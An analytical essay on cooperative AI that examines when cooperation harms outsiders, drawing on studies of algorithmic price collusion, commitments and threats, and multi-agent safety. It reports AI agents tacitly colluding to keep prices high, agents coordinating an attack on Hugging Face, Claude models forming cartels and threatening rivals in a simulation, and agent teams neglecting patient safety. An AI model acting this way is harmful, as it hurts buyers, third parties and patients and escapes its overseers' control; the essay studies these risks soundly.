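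Some proponents of cooperative AI answer six objections to it. To the objection that one well-aligned system is easier to oversee than many interacting ones, they reply that it would still be released among people and other programs. They accept that competition can produce cooperation, but only under conditions that AI deployments often lack, such as repeated interactions with identifiable partners. They think waiting for a catastrophe is unwise because technology is hard to change once people depend on it. They doubt that scale will solve the problem, since financial markets remain unpredictable after decades of better modelling. In their view, training a model to be helpful uses fixed human feedback and does not prepare it for people who adapt to it. They also argue that existing laws may not suffice if AI systems can find loopholes faster than regulators close them.

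The argument mainly serves the welfare aim, because "beneficial" is part of the definition of cooperation. Trivedi and colleagues ask which arrangements are sustainable when everybody adapts and what processes select the beneficial ones. This separates stability from welfare, as the two meanings of "normative" require. Their recommendations are prescriptive, mostly concern tests and institutions, and are closer to the planner perspective than to advice on building a single agent. Trivedi and colleagues do not cite the 2007 article.

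A critic could first object that the mathematical result assumes other agents' adaptations hurt the system, when they can also help. If the column player in the example had always chosen Left, a row player who switched to Up would soon see it move to Right, and would earn 3 instead of 1. Down would still have looked better on the old data, so the example supports the warning about static tests, but not a general claim that other agents' adaptations work against the system. Opponent-aware learners such as LOLA already calculate a term like the second one in the formula and use it to their advantage, though only when they have a good model of how the other agent learns.

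Young described simple rules that lead players to an approximate equilibrium without predicting one another, so the difficulty of prediction also proves less than it seems to. Those rules can be slow and do not favour good equilibria, so Trivedi and colleagues could answer that selection is still unsolved. But they do not say how to recognise a good equilibrium. They measure the risk of a deployment as the welfare of the old equilibrium minus that of the new one, and allow welfare to be either the sum of the payoffs or the smallest payoff. If a system moves two parties from (8, 2) to (5, 4), the risk is 1 by the sum, which makes the deployment harmful, but −2 by the minimum, which makes it beneficial.

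Their evidence on scale is also dated, because the language models they cite as failing in repeated games are from 2023 or earlier. In *CoopEval*, newer models mostly proposed contracts that made cooperation worthwhile, but they still defected when the rules gave them no reason to cooperate. This suggests that more capable agents are better at using institutions but still need them, which partly supports Trivedi and colleagues' position.

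The most serious objection to Trivedi and colleagues' argument is that it combines two kinds of failure. A self-undermining system does badly by its owner's standard, so the owner has a reason to fix it, but a system that moves society to a worse equilibrium may serve its owner very well. Trivedi and colleagues use pricing programs that learn to keep prices high as an example of harm from solipsistic design, but the sellers profit from those prices. Tests with adaptive partners would show a company the first kind of failure. They could reveal the second only if the testers counted customers' losses, and the company would still need a reason to act on those losses.

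## When cooperation is not the good outcome

Two shops that cooperate by keeping their prices high harm their customers. Trivedi and colleagues would not call this cooperation, because their definition covers only the selection of beneficial equilibria.

The word "cooperation" has three uses in this literature. It can describe a pattern of behaviour, such as choosing the move labelled "cooperate" in a payoff table. It can express a judgement that an outcome is good for the people it affects. It can also name a design goal, such as building agents with cooperative skills. A researcher can observe cooperation without approving of it, and can approve of low prices that exist only because sellers failed to cooperate.

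Arguments go wrong when they start with one use and finish with another. A tempting case for cooperative AI runs as follows:

1. Better cooperative skills bring larger gains to the parties.
2. Gains to the parties are gains to society.
3. So building such skills makes AI safer.

The conclusion also needs the unstated premise that agents which cooperate well for good ends are safe. Dafoe and colleagues, who did not argue this way, warned in 2020 that agents can use their ability to cooperate to exclude others, and that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

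### Sellers who learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning programs compete as sellers of similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. With two sellers charging p₁ and p₂, the share of potential buyers who choose seller i is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

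The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. In the equilibrium of a single round, both sellers charge about 1.47, which economists treat as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. If these were the only two prices and there were 100 potential buyers, the sellers would earn the following profits, with the row seller's first:

| | High price | Low price |
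|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Low price** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is the cooperative move. The table leaves out the buyers, whose gain economists measure as the difference between what the product is worth to them and its price. In this model, the average gain is 0.25 times the natural logarithm of the denominator above. When both sellers move from the low price to the high one, together they earn about 23 more and the buyers lose about 39, so the total falls by 16. Buyers lose more than sellers gain partly because the share who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%, and many of these people would have paid more than the product cost to make.

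Calvano and colleagues' programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They experimented at random to begin with, then less and less. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, normally until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where π̄ is the average profit per seller, π^N the competitive profit and π^M the monopoly profit. The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how the programs learned and experimented. With the settings that the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

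High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which cannot punish anyone, priced almost competitively. This is good evidence that punishment held the prices up. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs "restart cooperation" after a price war, and also that the findings should worry competition authorities. These statements are consistent because "cooperation" here describes only what the sellers do.

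The study is weaker evidence about real markets. In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to converge. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering. That drop would count as a failure to cooperate with strangers on a benchmark like Melting Pot, but buyers would benefit from it.

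### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. Each agent could see up to 100 past rounds of prices and write notes for later rounds, but could not communicate with its rival.

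The team ran 21 sessions with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales led to an average price of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. The other prompt, which only repeated the importance of profit, led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

To find out why, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set a higher price than in the original run. Reasoning about avoiding price wars therefore contributed to the high prices, although nobody had instructed the agents to avoid them. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-only prompt. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

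A merchant could cause this harm in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four language models in markets with four sellers. Each was its developer's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. When all the sellers in a market used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and drove buyers away, which shows that poor coordination between sellers does not always benefit customers.

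In mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose prices stayed a few cents below. When Fish and colleagues paired their two prompts, the agent with the higher price also earned less. These results complicate the claim that cooperative skills benefit the parties. The sellers gained as a group, but a firm choosing a model for its own profit would prefer one that follows price increases to one that leads them.

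Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how a company deploys them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents competing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they saw a full record of past prices and chose a new price every round. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents instead saw summaries and chose a set of probabilities over prices to use for the next 25 rounds. An auditor who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the problem. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law, which typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note.

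Two studies of collusion between AI sellers count it as a success when the sellers stop cooperating, but their results differ on how well a prompt can achieve this. In Garra (2026), *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a warning in the prompt reduced high prices but did not end them. Making sellers pay expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new competitor had the strongest effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices almost down to cost. The difference may come from the models or the wording, so a regulator would be unwise to rely on a warning alone.

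Cooperation can harm investors outside the cooperating group, as well as buyers. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

### Threats and closed coalitions

In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, competing models could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Keeping to that price would have made it a better partner for the other sellers but would have been worse for the customers.

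The ability to make binding commitments can also harm one of the parties directly, though in some cases it benefits both. Suppose a buyer pays 4 in advance for goods that are worth 6 to the buyer and cost the seller 1 to deliver. Once the seller has the money, it does better by not delivering. A buyer who expects this won't pay. If the seller can bind itself to deliver, the trade goes ahead, and the buyer gains 2 and the seller 3.

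Now suppose an agent demands 4 from a target and threatens an attack in which the attacker would lose 1 and the target 6. If the attacker can't bind itself to attack, the target can safely refuse, because the attacker would then be better off doing nothing. If the attacker can bind itself, the target does better to comply and lose 4 instead of 6. The seller and the attacker each bind themselves to an action that would lose them 1 and that they would rather not take when the time comes. The seller takes that loss in every trade, but the attacker takes it only if the target refuses. A test of whether an agent can bind itself would give the same result for the honest seller and the extortionist.

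The threat also shows how little the sum of payoffs can reveal. If the target pays, the attacker gains exactly what the target loses, so the sum does not change. Only if the target refuses and the attacker carries out the attack does the sum fall, by 7.

Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose three delivery companies would earn 5 each by sharing a network, but two of them could shut out the third and earn 6 each, leaving it with nothing. The pair would gain 2, but the total would fall from 15 to 12. Agents that are good at finding and trusting a partner make this easier. Wider cooperation could recover the lost efficiency, since all three companies would do better than under exclusion if they shared the network and divided the proceeds 6.5, 6.5 and 2. But the third company would still get much less than an equal share because the other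 two could exclude it.

Exclusion can also be useful, for instance when traders refuse to deal with a known cheat. The same behaviour can do good or harm, depending on whom the group excludes and why.

### Cooperative teams and safety

Even agents that share a legitimate goal are not necessarily safer together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

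With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts, so they were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe or to act when it was not. Giving them a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make an agent responsible for meeting them.

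The comparison treats the single agent's choice as correct. That is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. The result is still evidence against the idea that better communication, one of the skills Dafoe and colleagues list, is enough to make a group safer.

Training agents to work together can encourage them to do so when they should not. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson discusses an incident in which OpenAI agents meant to work independently coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important role in making them defer to one another.

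Developers cannot prevent collusion just by training agents to compete, because such training can itself lead to collusion. Claude models formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business, which Anthropic attributed to business training and to training that made the models resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without this material. Anderson wants agents to gain the benefits of coordination without secretly colluding, but says researchers are far from knowing how to balance such aims.

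### Differential progress

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that understanding other agents can help with deception and manipulation, and that the ability to honour agreements can also make threats credible. It therefore seeks "differential progress", which means supporting research that helps skills that raise social welfare in many environments, even if they aren't harmless, to advance faster than "dual-use" skills that also help an agent to deceive, manipulate or disempower others.

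To apply it, a funder has to sort skills into the two groups. A project might, for example, help agents sustain cooperation with partners they cannot talk to. That skill could stop fishing companies from emptying a lake of fish, but it could also help shops keep prices high. In the market with two sellers, whether high prices are a good outcome depends mostly on whose welfare is counted. If only the sellers count, high prices increase the sum, the minimum and the product of their gains, so the choice of welfare function hardly matters. If the buyers count too, high prices reduce the total by 16 and leave the buyers 39 worse off.

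Whether high prices are the better outcome can also depend on how much each party counts. If the sellers were poor farmers and the buyer a rich company, a funder might give more weight to the sellers' gains. High prices would then be better once a unit of money for a seller counted about 1.7 times as much as a unit for the buyer.

For commitment, the choice of welfare function matters even when everyone agrees on who counts. Suppose half of an agent's commitments support trades like the one above and half support threats that the target gives in to. The average total gain is 2.5, so a utilitarian would favour the skill. But the smaller of the two gains is 2 in a trade and −4 under a threat, an average of −1, so an egalitarian would oppose it. If threats were rare enough, the egalitarian would favour it too. Judging a skill across "many environments" therefore also requires someone to decide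 how much weight to give each environment.

A funder can still apply the policy in clear cases without settling on a welfare function. For example, helping two programmers' agents merge their work usually benefits everyone involved. A funder could also prefer projects that look good under several welfare functions and be more cautious about the others. But it must still decide whose gains and losses to include, since leaving the buyers out is also a decision.

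The policy may be easier to apply to rules than to skills. Making sellers pay damages for high prices, as in Garra's experiment, protects buyers without making the agents worse at sharing a fishery.

Some researchers are trying to measure the harmful side directly. The Cooperative AI Foundation awarded 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a project from 2025 to 2026 to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities and model the risks at different levels of capability. According to the grant description, some of these capabilities, such as making commitments more credible, are also essential for cooperation. A high score would show that a system could coerce others, but a funder would also need to know how much the same skill helps it cooperate and how likely the system is to use it for threats.

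Another of the foundation's grants supports work by Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, on how AI systems acquire goals such as spite, a desire to see others do badly. She is studying whether a model is more likely to acquire such a goal during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour consistent with that goal. If so, developers could reduce the risk of spite by changing the data, without making the model less able to keep its promises.
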